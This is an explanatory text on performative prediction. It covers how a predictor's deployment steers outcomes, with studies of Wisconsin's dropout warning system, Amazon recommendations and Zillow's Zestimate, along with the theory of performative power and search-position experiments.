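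Those graduation rates don't show what the labels did, because high-risk students were less likely to graduate in the first place. To isolate the effect of the label, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. DEWS added a margin of about 0.03 to each student's score and assigned the high-risk label if the result was below 0.785. A student with a score of 0.754 was therefore high-risk, while a student with 0.756 was moderate-risk. The analysis fits this equation to students near the cut-off:

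chance of graduating = a + b·d + H·(τ + c·d)

Here d is the distance from the cut-off, and H is 1 for high-risk students and 0 for moderate-risk students. The equation describes one straight line on each side of the cut-off, and τ is the gap between the two lines at the cut-off.

The main analysis covers 1,888 students within 0.01 of the cut-off, all in districts that logged in at least once a year. Labeling students high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised their graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). Labeling students moderate-risk instead of low-risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Neither result rules out an effect of zero. The researchers would have needed about four times as many students near the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4.8 points.

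The design assumes that graduation rates would not have jumped at the cut-off if everyone had received the same label. This would be false if someone had moved particular students across the cut-off, or if another programme had used the same one. Perdomo and colleagues found no unusual concentration of students on either side. Students just above and just below the cut-off also had similar attendance, family incomes and other characteristics. These checks support the assumption, but they can't detect differences that nobody recorded.

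They also tried wider and narrower bands around the cut-off:

| Distance from cut-off | Students | Estimated effect (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.005 | 952 | 5.7 | −4 to 15.5 |
| Up to 0.01 | 1,888 | 4.8 | −2 to 11.6 |
| Up to 0.02 | 3,461 | 2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |

A wider band gives a more precise estimate but depends more on the lines being straight. Perdomo and colleagues consider their conclusion robust because all three intervals include zero. But doubling the band halves the estimate, so the figure of 5 points is not settled.

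### Whether DEWS learned or steered

DEWS's ability to sort students came mostly from learning. If schools' help worked, it brought high-risk students' graduation rates closer to everyone else's, which made DEWS look worse at sorting. Steering could have made it look better only if the labels harmed students, for instance by lowering teachers' expectations. Even at the harmful ends of the two confidence intervals, the labels would together have reduced graduation rates by less than five percentage points, while the gap between low-risk and high-risk students was at least 27 points.

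Perdomo and colleagues also trained a model using only facts about schools and districts. Of the 11% of students this model rated least likely to graduate, 68% graduated. When a model also used facts about individual students, 61% of its lowest-rated 11% graduated. Much of the predictive power therefore came from differences between schools, which individual risk labels are unlikely to have created.

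The scores were much less accurate as probabilities than as a ranking. White students with scores around 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time. Successful help would produce an error in this direction, but an effect of about five points cannot explain a 45-point error.

Steering can raise or lower squared error. If help raises a student's chance of graduating by δ, the expected squared error of a score q changes by δ(1 − 2q). At the cut-off, q is about 0.755, so a rise of 4.8 percentage points lowers the squared error by 0.024, which is a positive steering gain. For a student with a score of 0.3, the same rise would increase the squared error by 0.019. If an analyst treats "high risk" as a prediction that the student will not graduate, the help makes that prediction wrong 4.8 percentage points more often, even at the cut-off.

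Of the four losses, Wisconsin's records directly provide only the live loss of DEWS. They don't include the loss the same scores would have had if schools had never seen them. The regression discontinuity provides a small part of that loss, for students near the cut-off who would otherwise have had a moderate label. There was no earlier system, so the state's average graduation rate would have to stand in for the old model's predictions.

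Those 1,888 students are less than 1% of the total. A student with a 30% chance of graduating may benefit more from a school's attention than one near the cut-off, or may need help that the school can't provide. If the effect was nevertheless 4.8 points for all the students labelled high-risk (about 11% of the total), the average squared error across the state would have changed by between a fall of 0.003 and a rise of 0.005, depending on those students' scores.

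Perdomo and colleagues looked for influence away from the cut-off by predicting from predictions, the method described in the previous section. The test relied on the department retraining DEWS every year, which meant that similar students in different years could get different scores. A new model had a squared error of 0.052 whether or not it used the DEWS outputs. Perdomo and colleagues caution that the yearly changes may not have been random enough for the test to work. The test also had little chance of detecting an effect of the size they had estimated. If a high-risk label raised graduation by 4.8 percentage points, knowing who had the label would reduce the squared error by at most 0.11 × 0.89 × 0.048², or about 0.0002, which is too small to show at three decimal places.

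Randomised trials of similar systems have also found little effect. Perdomo and colleagues summarise one that the US Department of Education ran in 73 schools. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in schools with an early warning system, but suspensions and low grades were no less common.

### Traffic shocks at Amazon

About 30% of visits to Amazon's product pages in 2013–14 came from clicks on recommendations, but some of those visits might have happened without the recommendations. Someone buying winter gloves might click on a recommended hat when they would otherwise have searched for one. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, estimated how many of these visits would have happened anyway. They used nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people who had installed a Microsoft toolbar and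 agreed to share their history.

Their method uses demand shocks, which are sudden jumps in visits to one product. Suppose the gloves normally get 100 visits a day, and 12 visitors click on the recommended hat. One day a newspaper praises the gloves, and visits rise to 600 and clicks to 27. The 500 extra visits bring 15 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. If the newspaper's readers had no plans to look for a hat, the recommendation caused those 15 clicks. At the same rate, the recommendation causes three of the 12 clicks on an ordinary day, and the other nine would have happened anyway.

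The key assumption is that the shock does not increase demand for the recommended product. For example, when the writer George Saunders appeared on television to promote a new book, some viewers probably became interested in his older books too. Amazon recommended those books on the new book's page, so some of the extra clicks would have happened without the recommendation.

To check for this, Sharma and colleagues counted direct visits, such as those from searches, to each recommended product. If the television appearance had made people want the older books, more people would have searched for them too. The researchers kept a shock only if direct visits to every recommended product had varied over the preceding week by no more than 30% of the jump in visits to the first product.

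The study found 4,774 shocks in which visits rose at least fivefold, and about 90% passed this check. About 3% of the extra visits led to a click on a recommendation. This implies that at least 75% of clicks on recommendations would have happened anyway.

The click rate was about 4% with the loosest version of the check and fell as the check became stricter. Some of this fall would be expected if the check was removing shocks that raised demand for both products. However, a strict check also favours recommended products that hardly anyone visits, which makes the estimate too low. The results changed little when Sharma and colleagues left out the Christmas shopping season or changed the definition of a shock.

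### Why a share of clicks is not a share of loss

This study breaks down clicks rather than prediction loss, so it measures how recommendations changed what people did, but not whether Amazon's predictions became more accurate. Recommendations can cause many clicks and still have a negative steering gain.

Suppose Amazon predicts that each visitor to the gloves page has a 12% chance of going on to view the hat. With the recommendation, 12% do, but only 9% would have done so without it. The recommendation therefore causes a quarter of the views, as in the study. The prediction's expected squared error is 0.106 with the recommendation and 0.083 without it, so the steering gain is about −0.023. The gain is negative even though the recommendation moved people's behaviour towards the prediction, because views of the hat are rare and making them more common makes them harder to predict.

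The study recovers none of the four losses because its data contain no predictions. The browsing records show which recommendations people clicked, but not the probability Amazon assigned to each click. To calculate the steering gain, an analyst would need Amazon's predicted probability for each visitor and product, including products it did not display. The analyst would also need to know whether each visitor viewed the product by any route, and how likely they were to do so without the recommendation. Calculating the learning gain would require an older model's predictions for the same visitors.

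The 25% figure also covers only the list headed "Customers who bought this also bought", which Amazon did not tailor to each visitor. It reflects a particular mix of products and visitors, because e-books made up an unusually large share of the shocks and people who arrived during a shock were more likely than usual to be strongly interested in that type of product.

If the figure applied to all of Amazon's recommendations, they would have caused about 8% of visits to product pages. Sharma and colleagues note that this is close to the 5–9% increase in page views that recommendations produced in a randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site. They consider their estimate an upper bound on the effect of the whole system, because shoppers would probably search more if Amazon removed every recommendation.

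### Whether Zillow's estimates move house prices

The American property website Zillow publishes estimates of market value, called Zestimates, for about 116 million homes. The company writes that Zestimates are "designed to track the market, not drive it". Several economists have tested whether Zestimates also drive the market.

Comparing Zestimates with sale prices cannot show whether the Zestimate influences prices, because a new kitchen may raise both. In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2022) instead used Zillow's updates to its algorithm in April, June and October 2019. They collected data on about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. An update might, for instance, add more value for a second bathroom. If sellers of homes with two bathrooms then immediately raised their asking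 prices compared with other sellers, the Zestimate probably caused the rise.

Fu and colleagues found that a 1% higher Zestimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.73%. Zillow then updates the Zestimate using the asking price. Among homes with the same asking price, a 1% higher updated Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.08%. This second estimate comes from only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005% to 0.16%.

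The design assumes that buyers and sellers did not independently change how they valued a second bathroom when Zillow did. This is more plausible over short periods, so Fu and colleagues repeated the analysis using only data from about a month before and after each update. The effect on asking prices fell to 0.58%, and the effect on sale prices rose slightly to 0.10%. When they also tried leaving out the June update, the effect on asking prices remained similar, but the effect on sale prices became smaller and less certain.

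Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, also used algorithm updates. They estimated that sale prices move by 15% of a change in the Zestimate, so a $10,000 higher Zestimate adds $1,500 to the expected sale price. Fu and colleagues found a smaller effect, 0.08%, but they measured the effect on buyers once the asking price is fixed, which leaves out any influence through the asking price.

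Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, studied 120,482 home sales around Philadelphia between 2017 and 2019 and also found that sale prices respond to shocks in the Zestimate. Yu's results suggest that people rely on the Zestimate more when a home's value is harder to agree on. An average effect may therefore overstate the Zestimate's influence on the price of a standard flat in a large block and understate it for an unusual house.

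The dissertation *Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market* reports influence in the same direction. Sellers whose homes had inflated Zestimates asked for too much, later cut their prices by 2% on average and took three days longer to sell. They still received more than sellers of similar homes with Zestimates that were too low.

### What this means for Zillow's error rates

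As of July 2025, Zillow reported that its home value estimates had a median error of 7.01% for homes that were not on the market and 1.83% for homes that were. *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, an estate agent's guide for sellers by Firks, quotes 7.20% and 1.78%, dated August 2026. Zillow calculates these errors by comparing its estimates with sale prices, which the estimates may have influenced.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose each sale price moves a fraction k of the way from what the home would have fetched without a Zestimate towards the Zestimate. Then:

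published error = (1 − k) × error without influence

With k = 0.15, the published error of 7.01% would have been about 8.2% if nobody had seen the Zestimate, so the steering gain is about 1.2 percentage points.

This assumes that showing people a correct Zestimate would leave the price unchanged. The studies of algorithm updates cannot test this, because they compare higher Zestimates with lower ones, not with no Zestimate at all. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* gives some reason to doubt the assumption. The paper finds that the Zestimate reduces uncertainty, which lets sellers hold out for buyers who particularly value the home, so even a correct estimate could raise the price.

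The Zestimate's median error is much lower for homes on the market (1.83%) than for homes off the market (7.01%), mainly because of the asking price. Zillow says it uses listing data, which "provides valuable signals about the home's eventual sale price". A seller may know about a renovation that is missing from public records, and buyers usually negotiate from the asking price. If buyers' response to the updated Zestimate is 0.08, hiding it from them would raise the median error only from 1.83% to about 2.0%, a small fraction of the gap between the two groups.

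But sellers set the asking price partly by looking at the earlier Zestimate, so some of the information Zillow gains when a home is listed is its own earlier estimate. Zillow's error rates do not show how much. To judge how much the algorithm adds, we would at least need to know how far the asking price alone is from the sale price. For a homeowner who has not yet listed, the relevant error rate is 7%, not 2%.

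When Zillow updates its algorithm, an outsider can sometimes recover three of the four losses:

| | Homes sold before the update | Homes sold after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | Available to anyone who saved the estimates on display | Missing, because Zillow no longer displays the old algorithm's estimates |
| New algorithm | Available if Zillow recalculates its past estimates | Available from the estimates on display |

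The recalculated estimates appear in the graph of a home's past Zestimates. Fu and colleagues point out that this graph shows what the current algorithm would have estimated, not what buyers and sellers saw at the time. It can be used as a backtest of the current algorithm, but someone who mistook it for a record of past predictions would credit the old algorithm with the new one's accuracy. Zillow says these estimates use only information from before each date, but it doesn't recalculate them after every update. Fu and colleagues saw the graph change after the April and October updates but not after the June one.

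This backtest can overstate the new algorithm's error. Suppose a house would sell for $400,000 without any Zestimate. The old algorithm displays $440,000, and with k = 0.15 the house sells for $406,000. A new algorithm that correctly values it at $400,000 has a backtest error of $6,000. Once Zillow displays the new estimate, an identical house sells for $400,000 and the error is zero. The $6,000 counts as a steering gain, although the error fell only because the old estimate stopped distorting the price.

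An estimate of influence can help explain why the Zestimate's error fell after an update in June 2021. Malik and Manzoor report that the average error was 4.36% in the three months before the update and 3.41% in the three months after. If k was 0.15 before the update, the error without influence was about 5.1%. Greater reliance on the Zestimate could explain the whole fall only if k had more than doubled, to about 0.34. This seems unlikely, especially because Zillow also widened the price range it displays around each estimate, which should make people trust the estimate less. Better estimates probably explain much of the fall, but the housing market may also have become easier to predict.

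### Whether the influence builds up

Zillow trains its algorithm on sale prices that earlier Zestimates have influenced. In Malik and Manzoor's mathematical model of this loop, the algorithm's error looks smaller than it is because sale prices have moved towards its estimates. Sellers see the small error and rely on the algorithm more, which makes the error look smaller still. If nobody corrects this, steering alone eventually reduces live loss to zero, because sale prices match the estimates exactly and have no connection to what buyers would otherwise have paid.

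Fu and colleagues are more optimistic. They simulated 10,000 similar homes and raised all the Zestimates by an average of 20%. Prices jumped but returned to normal after about 60 weeks, because people passed on only part of the error at each step. They also studied postcode areas where sale prices had risen or fallen unusually at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The differences between these areas disappeared within a few months.

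These results conflict less than they seem to. Malik and Manzoor agree with Fu and colleagues that a mistake about a single home gradually fades, but they worry that people will increasingly rely on the Zestimate as its reported error falls. The simulation by Fu and colleagues keeps that reliance constant. Researchers would need to estimate k repeatedly over several years to find out who is right about Zillow. If k stays near 0.15, steering will keep reducing the published error by about the same proportion, and any further fall in that error would have to come from better estimates or a more predictable market.

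## Performative power and the limit it sets on steering gains

If a firm can barely influence people, steering cannot explain much of a fall in its loss. An outsider may therefore be able to judge an accuracy claim by considering how much the firm could influence people, without measuring the effect of each launch. *Performative Power* defines this ability to influence people and shows how it limits what a firm can gain from steering.

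### The definition

Performative power, P, is the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause by any action in a stated set:

P = sup over f in F of (1/N) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

The sum runs over every person u in a population U of N people.

| Symbol | Meaning | On the invented video platform |
|---|---|---|
| U | The people of interest | All users |
| z(u) | Person u's data as things stand | Whether the user watches the video under the old model |
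| f and F | One action, and the set of all actions considered | One prediction for each type of user, and all such pairs between 0 and 1 |
| z_f(u) | The same person's data if the firm took action f | Whether the user would watch with those predictions |
| dist | The distance between two data points | 1 if the user watches in one case but not the other, otherwise 0 |
| E | The expected value, since chance affects behaviour | The probability that the user's choice differs |
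| sup | The highest value that any action reaches or approaches | The result for the most influential pair of predictions |

A prediction of 1 raises the share of the first type who watch from 70% to 95%, and a prediction of 0 lowers the share of the second type from 30% to 5%. If nobody moves the opposite way, a quarter of each type changes behavior. No other pair of predictions moves more people, so P is 0.25.

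The distance has no sign, so increases and decreases don't cancel. The new model in the worked example, which predicts 0.8 and 0.2, makes one type of user 15 percentage points more likely to watch and the other 15 points less likely. Total views stay the same, but the average distance is 0.15.

P also depends on the predictions the platform starts from. If the platform had already deployed predictions of 1 and 0, it could move the first type from 95% to 45% by reversing them. P would then be 0.5, although the platform and its users are the same.

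### Viewers, video makers and the choices behind a figure

Performative power is a family of measures, because an analyst has to choose the population, data, distance and actions. *Performative Power* illustrates these choices with video services such as YouTube and Twitch.

An analyst studying viewers could use the change in hours each person spends watching a certain genre, such as radical content, as the distance. Suppose a new ranking leads one viewer in ten to watch five more hours a week and has no effect on the rest. The average change is half an hour across all viewers but five hours among those affected. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, power over the whole population is at least the power over a group multiplied by that group's share of the population. Power over the whole population can therefore be small even when power over a minority is large.

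Video makers may also change a video's length, subject or description to do better in the same ranking, so the analyst could record those features instead. If makers stretch their videos from eight minutes to twelve, an analyst studying the burden on makers would base the distance on the cost of producing four more minutes, while one studying viewers would base it on how the change affects them. The two distances can differ widely because four minutes of padding may add little to one maker's costs and still waste the time of a million people.

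Adding actions to the set can raise P but never lower it. An auditor who includes switching off all recommendations will probably report more power than one who considers only small changes to the ranking. The set can also contain a single action. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, note that the definition can be used in advance to ask what a platform could do, or afterward to measure what a known change did.

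The limit on steering gains fixes most of these choices. The data must include every feature and outcome that enters the loss, and the actions must include every model the firm might deploy. Performative power measured only by hours spent on one genre, for example, does not limit the steering gain of a model that predicts clicks.

### The limit and its proof

The main result compares two models. Let T be the model that best fits data collected under some earlier model φ, and let O be the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest live loss available. *Performative Power* proves that:

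Risk(T, D(T)) ≤ Risk(O, D(O)) + 4LP

L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit of distance. On the video platform, a prediction q has a squared error of (1 − q)² if the user watches and q² if not. These differ by |1 − 2q|, which is at most 1, so L = 1.

The proof uses the Wasserstein distance between two populations, which is the smallest average distance that data points would have to move to turn one population into the other.

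1. When the firm deploys a model, people move from their current data to their new data. This is one way of turning the current population into the new one, and the average movement is at most P. The Wasserstein distance between the two populations is therefore at most P.
2. Two models can push people in opposite directions, so the populations they produce may be up to 2P apart. Predictions of 1 and 0 for the first type of user lead 95% and 45% of them to watch, a difference of 0.5.
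3. A fixed model's average loss changes by at most L times the distance between two populations. Moving from one model's population to another's therefore changes it by at most 2LP.

Three comparisons then connect the two live losses:

- Risk(T, D(T)) ≤ Risk(T, D(φ)) + 2LP, by step 3.
- Risk(T, D(φ)) ≤ Risk(O, D(φ)), because T is the best fit to that population.
- Risk(O, D(φ)) ≤ Risk(O, D(O)) + 2LP, by step 3 again.

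Combining them gives the limit of 4LP. If the loss is also strongly convex, the parameters of T and O cannot be far apart when P is small.

Earlier results about retraining measured influence by the sensitivity of the distribution map. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, this is the most the population can move, in Wasserstein distance, for each unit of change in the model's parameters. Performative power measures the total movement instead. If people react sharply to tiny changes in a model but never move far, sensitivity is high and performative power is low.

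Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a firm without performative power to a price taker. A wheat farmer who sells a tiny part of the world's harvest has to accept the market price and can only decide how best to respond to it. A firm with no performative power can only fit its predictions to the population as it is. A firm with high power is more like a price maker, such as the only cinema in a town, because it can change the conditions it faces. But power doesn't guarantee a gain in accuracy. A traffic service may have great power over drivers and still make forecasts that turn out wrong because drivers respond to them.

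### The limit on the video platform

The model that best fits the old population predicts 0.7 and 0.3. Its live loss is 0.17, which is 0.12 more than the optimal model's 0.05. The limit on this gap is 4 × 1 × 0.25 = 1. The limit holds but is useless here, because squared error can't be negative, so no model could lower the loss by more than 0.17.

The three comparisons show where the slack comes from:

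| Comparison | What the proof allows | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| T, from the old population to its own | Loss rises by up to 0.5 | Loss falls from 0.21 to 0.17 |
| T replaced by O on the old population | Loss stays the same or rises | Loss rises from 0.21 to 0.30 |
| O, from the old population to its own | Loss falls by up to 0.5 | Loss falls from 0.30 to 0.05 |

The proof has to cover the case where people respond to T in the most damaging way, whereas these users move towards its predictions. It also covers training data collected under any past model. If the data were collected under the model currently in use, each population is at most P away from the training population, so the limit halves to 2LP, which is still 0.5.

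The same reasoning gives a simpler limit on the steering gain itself. The steering gain compares one model's loss on two populations, so it needs only one step of the proof. If the reference is the model currently in use, then:

steering gain ≤ LP

On the platform, this limit is 0.25, which equals the steering gain of the optimal model. An auditor who can see the predictions can set a tighter limit. For predictions of 0.8 and 0.2, the loss changes by only 0.6 when a user's choice changes, so the steering gain is at most 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, compared with an actual gain of 0.09.

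This limit becomes useful when influence is weak. Suppose predictions affect users a tenth as strongly, so that P is 0.025. If the platform's loss fell by 0.12 and nothing else changed, steering contributed at most 0.025 and learning at least 0.095. The original limit on the gap between the retrained model and the optimal one is still very loose, at 0.1 when the actual gap is about 0.0004. In this example, the gap shrinks roughly with the square of the influence, while the limit shrinks only in proportion to it.

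An outsider can apply the simpler limit without knowing the firm's predictions. In the earlier illustration based on Amazon, a recommendation raised the share of visitors who viewed a hat from 9% to 12%. If the recommendation discouraged no one from viewing the hat, the steering gain in squared error must lie between −0.03 and 0.03, whatever Amazon predicted. With a prediction of 12% for every visitor, the gain was −0.023.

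The theorem gives no limit for losses that have no finite L. Logarithmic loss is one example, because its penalty grows without bound as a wrong prediction approaches certainty. If the firm keeps its predictions between 1% and 99%, L is finite, at about 4.6. The error rate causes a similar problem when people can change their features. An applicant whose score rises from 599.9 to 600 may get a different decision, so a tiny change can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

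### Why experiments rarely supply the number needed

An experiment measures only the effects of the actions tested. P is the largest effect of any action in the set, so the experiment gives a lower bound on P, but ruling out steering requires an upper bound.

Suppose an auditor runs a trial of the new video model and finds an average movement of 0.15. If the auditor treats this as P, they would conclude that no model's steering gain can exceed 0.15, but the optimal model has a steering gain of 0.25. The trial showed that the platform can move people by at least 0.15, but not how far more extreme predictions would move them.

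A few kinds of evidence can provide an upper bound:

- If the action set contains only a few models, the firm can test them all. But a firm that has done this and kept the predictions can calculate each steering gain directly.
- If the analyst assumes a shape for people's response, such as a straight line, an experiment with a few predictions can be extended to the rest. The upper bound is then only as reliable as the assumption.
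- If predictions reach only 2% of people and have no effect on anyone else, they can change at most 2% of yes-or-no outcomes. This limit is crude but needs no experiment.

Even for a single action, an experiment may not reveal the average distance in the definition, because that distance compares two potential outcomes for the same person and nobody can observe both. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues face this problem with web searches, since a user can't see two arrangements of results for the same search at once. They randomise the arrangement and compare averages.

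A change in the average can understate how many users changed their behaviour. When the share of first-type users who watch rises from 70% to 95%, perhaps 25% of them started watching and nobody stopped. But 30% could have started and 5% stopped, which makes the average distance 0.35. If a prediction of 0 lowers the share from 70% to 45%, anywhere from 25% to 85% of users may have changed their behaviour, so by the definition, P on the invented platform could be as high as 0.85.

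The proof requires only the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average movement consistent with the two populations. An analyst can calculate it from the shares in each group and use the result, 0.25. Another solution is to use each person's probability of watching as the data, instead of the choice itself. *Performative Power* does this when it studies the order in which a platform displays items. Either way, the analyst has to compare people with the same features, because the opposite movements of the two types would otherwise cancel.

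Finally, a firm may have power that it doesn't use. If the video platform keeps predicting 0.5 for everyone, it has no effect on users, but P is still 0.25. A high P is therefore no evidence that steering caused a particular fall in loss, but a low upper bound on P can show that steering caused little of it.

### Monopolies, alternatives and personalised rules

*Performative Power* uses strategic classification to study what gives a firm performative power. In this setting, people change their features but not their true outcomes. The model assumes that everyone knows the firm's decision rule and makes a change only if the decision is worth at least as much to them as the effort or expense of changing.

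Suppose a bank's loan is worth $500 to each applicant, and a credit union offers one worth $300 that requires no extra effort. Applicants will then spend at most $200 to improve their files for the bank. If the distance between two files is the cost of turning one into the other, the bank's performative power is at most $400 per applicant. The limit is twice the budget because an applicant may already have spent $200 changing the file in one direction, and a new rule could reward spending $200 in the opposite direction. The limit would fall to zero if the credit union's loan were also worth $500, and rise to $1,000 if there were no credit union.

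Personalised rules increase power further. Suppose three applicants have scores of 50, 60 and 70, and each is willing to raise their score by up to 10 points. If the bank accepts everyone with at least 70, only the second applicant raises their score, because the first would need 20 more points and the third already qualifies. No single threshold can move the three by more than 3.3 points on average. But if the bank requires 60 from the first, 70 from the second and 80 from the third, each gains 10 points. The general result assumes that the bank can use any rule and can identify each applicant by a feature they can't change.

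Hardt and Mendler-Dünner caution that if we assume people are perfectly rational, we predict abrupt responses that often don't match real behaviour. The $400 limit would not hold if applicants overspent because they misunderstood the bank's rule.

### When competition removes power

Two competing firms can be enough to reduce each firm's power to zero. The proof in *Performative Power* makes several assumptions:

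- The firms offer perfect substitutes, and each applicant goes to whichever is better for them, choosing the lower threshold in a tie.
- Each firm uses a threshold on one feature, and applicants with higher values are more likely to be good customers.
- A good customer earns a firm as much as a bad one costs it, and neither firm considers a threshold that would lose money.
- Both firms have settled on the same threshold, and neither could do better by changing it alone.

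If one firm raises its threshold, all its applicants go to the other firm, where they make the same effort as before. Their features don't change, so the first firm has influenced nobody. If it instead lowers its threshold, it attracts everyone, including enough bad customers to make a loss, which the assumptions rule out. This resembles Bertrand competition, where two sellers of identical goods undercut each other until neither makes a profit.

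Even with zero power, the shared threshold can still lead applicants to spend money to reach it, but neither firm can change what they do by acting alone. This result also depends on which actions the firms can take, since a firm willing to lose money for a while could still change applicants' behavior by lowering its threshold.

Applicants also have to know which firm is better for them. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) studies competing platforms that report on what they can offer a user. Access to more platforms can improve the available choices, but platforms can distort the user's choice by reporting strategically. If nobody assesses whether the reports are credible, there can be an equilibrium in which every platform distorts its reports as much as possible.

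A firm's power can also shrink gradually as the number of firms grows. *Performative Power* considers identical firms that divide users at random, while each firm's loss covers the whole population. With ten firms, each has at most a tenth of a monopolist's power. As more firms enter, their models approach the stable model of the monopoly market. If they collude, they regain the monopolist's power and choose the optimal model instead.

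On the invented video platform, the stable prediction for the first type is 0.9 and the optimal one is 1. With five competing platforms, each would still predict 1. With ten, each would predict about 0.944, and with a hundred, about 0.904. A handful of competitors may therefore be too few to remove the incentive to exaggerate.

This result depends on each platform predicting the behaviour of both its own users and its rivals' users. If each platform predicts only for its own users, it can move them as far as a monopolist could, and the best prediction remains 1 however many platforms there are. Kehrenberg and colleagues draw a similar distinction between firms that share one population and firms that each have their own customers. A small market share limits a firm's power over the whole market but may not limit its power over its own users.

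### Power and harm

*Performative Power* describes performative power as a "potential for harm to users", but treats harm and power as separate concepts. Since the distance has no sign, a school district that helps struggling pupils graduate can have as much performative power as one that discourages them.

The paper gives a case in which using power to improve accuracy makes people worse off. Suppose, for example, that applicants with a score of 60 repay half the time, and higher scores mean a better chance of repayment. Each applicant can raise their score by up to 10 points without becoming more likely to repay, and a 10-point increase costs exactly as much as the loan is worth to them. A bank that trains its model on old data will set its threshold at 60. Applicants who score between 50 and 60 then raise their scores to 60 and get loans, although most of them will default.

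A bank that anticipates this sets the threshold at 70. Only applicants who started at 60 or more can reach it, so the bank's decisions are as accurate as they were before anyone adapted. But applicants who started between 60 and 70 now have to pay to qualify, and one who started at exactly 60 spends the loan's entire value. The bank raises the threshold by as much as it can get applicants to raise their scores, so the burden on them grows with its performative power.

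To measure harm with P, an analyst has to choose data that include what matters to people, a distance that reflects their interests, and actions that the firm actually takes. Even then, P covers only what the analyst records. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) defines power more broadly, as roughly the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. A platform that changes what people believe without changing what they click has power in this sense, even though it has no performative power over clicks.

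In a plain-language summary of *Performative Power*, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner write that whether a firm uses its power for good or bad depends largely on its incentives and how well they match users' interests. They suggest measuring performative power to identify markets that deserve further investigation.

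## Measuring performative power on real platforms

Outsiders rarely see a platform's algorithm, but they can observe, and sometimes change, what users see. Most measurements of performative power therefore start with a position effect, which is how many more clicks an item gets at the top of a page than one place lower. *Performative Power* converts this effect into a lower bound on P, the largest average change that the firm could cause by any action in a stated set.

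### How a position effect becomes a lower bound

Suppose a website gives every item a score for every viewer and displays the two highest-scoring items in order. The analyst describes each viewer by a list of probabilities, one for each item the viewer might choose and one for choosing nothing. The distance between two such lists is the sum of the absolute differences between their corresponding entries.

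The action set contains every change to the scoring that moves no score by more than δ, where δ is the widest gap between the top two scores for any viewer. One of these actions swaps the top two items for every viewer, so P is at least the average distance that this swap causes. That distance is at least the change in the probability that a viewer chooses the item that started on top. If the swap lowers this probability from 0.5 to 0.3 on average, P is at least 0.2.

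With this distance, the bound could be twice as high. The probabilities add up to 1, so if one item loses 0.2, the others must gain 0.2 in total, and the distance is at least 0.4.

Experiments usually swap items for only some viewers, but the bound concerns a swap for everyone, so the argument also assumes no spillovers between viewers. On a music site, a song moved to the top for everyone might become a hit, and people would then look for it because their friends were playing it.

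The action set may also include larger score changes than it seems to. Someone who types a bank's name almost certainly wants the bank's website, so that site may score far above the next result. Swapping the top two results for this person too requires a δ at least as large as that gap. An analyst who allows only small score changes can count only the viewers whose top two results were nearly tied.

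### Search advertisements

An advertisement at the top of a page may get more clicks because of its position or because it matches the search better. Google's auction tends to put advertisements that people are likely to click near the top, so a simple comparison of click rates mixes the two effects. *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators* (Narayanan and Kalyanam, 2015) separates them with a regression discontinuity, comparing advertisements that narrowly won a position with others that narrowly missed it.

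This requires knowing how competitors bid, which firms normally keep secret. According to *Sridhar Narayanan* (Zimmerman, 2015), the data came from four large retailers that had once competed. One had bought the other three, but for a time all four kept advertising separately.

Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per appearance. The second slot's average click rate was 0.0233, so 1,000 appearances would bring about 23 clicks there and 28 in the first slot. *Performative Power* treats each search as a separate viewer and concludes that P is at least 0.0048. Because the increase is about 21% of the second slot's click rate, the paper describes the firm's ability to shape clicks as substantial.

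The limit on steering gains depends on the absolute change of 0.0048 clicks per appearance, not the 21% relative change that an advertiser would care about. If swapping the top two advertisements were the most Google could do, steering could change the squared error of its click predictions by at most 0.0048. But Google can have a larger effect by removing the advertisement in the second slot, which would eliminate all of its 0.0233 clicks per appearance.

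Position effects also vary considerably within a page. Zimmerman reports that moving from third place to second brought no extra clicks, while moving from fourth to third in the right-hand column brought 10.7% more. Position mattered more for smaller advertisers and for consumers with little experience of the advertiser. Simple comparisons sometimes gave estimates three or four times the true effects, so an analyst who put raw differences in click rates into the bound could greatly overstate Google's power.

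### The Powermeter experiment

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues measured position effects on ordinary search results by randomising the results themselves. They built Powermeter, an extension for the Chrome browser that rearranges search pages without any help from Google or Microsoft. It works in four steps:

1. When a participant searches on Google or Bing, the extension hides the page before the results appear.
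2. It assigns the search at random to the normal page or to an altered one. If the participant repeats the search, the assignment stays the same.
3. It swaps results or hides advertisements and shopping boxes, then reveals the page. This usually takes about 40 milliseconds, too little for people to notice.
4. It records the position and type of whatever the participant clicks, but not the search terms or the websites visited.

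The experiment ran from September 2023 to January 2024 with 85 participants and recorded 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded each participant's first four days, when people might have behaved differently because they knew they were in a study. They also discarded pages on which the extension could not reliably identify the results. This left 45,625 clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

On Google's normal page, the top result received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, its share fell to 24%. The extension never added anything to a page, so the researchers measured the effect of advertisements and shopping boxes by comparing pages that showed them with pages where the extension had hidden them.

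| Change to the Google page | Result affected | Share of its clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Down one place | First | 44% |
| Down two places | First | More than half |
| Down one place | Second | 39% |
| Shopping box added | First | 23% |
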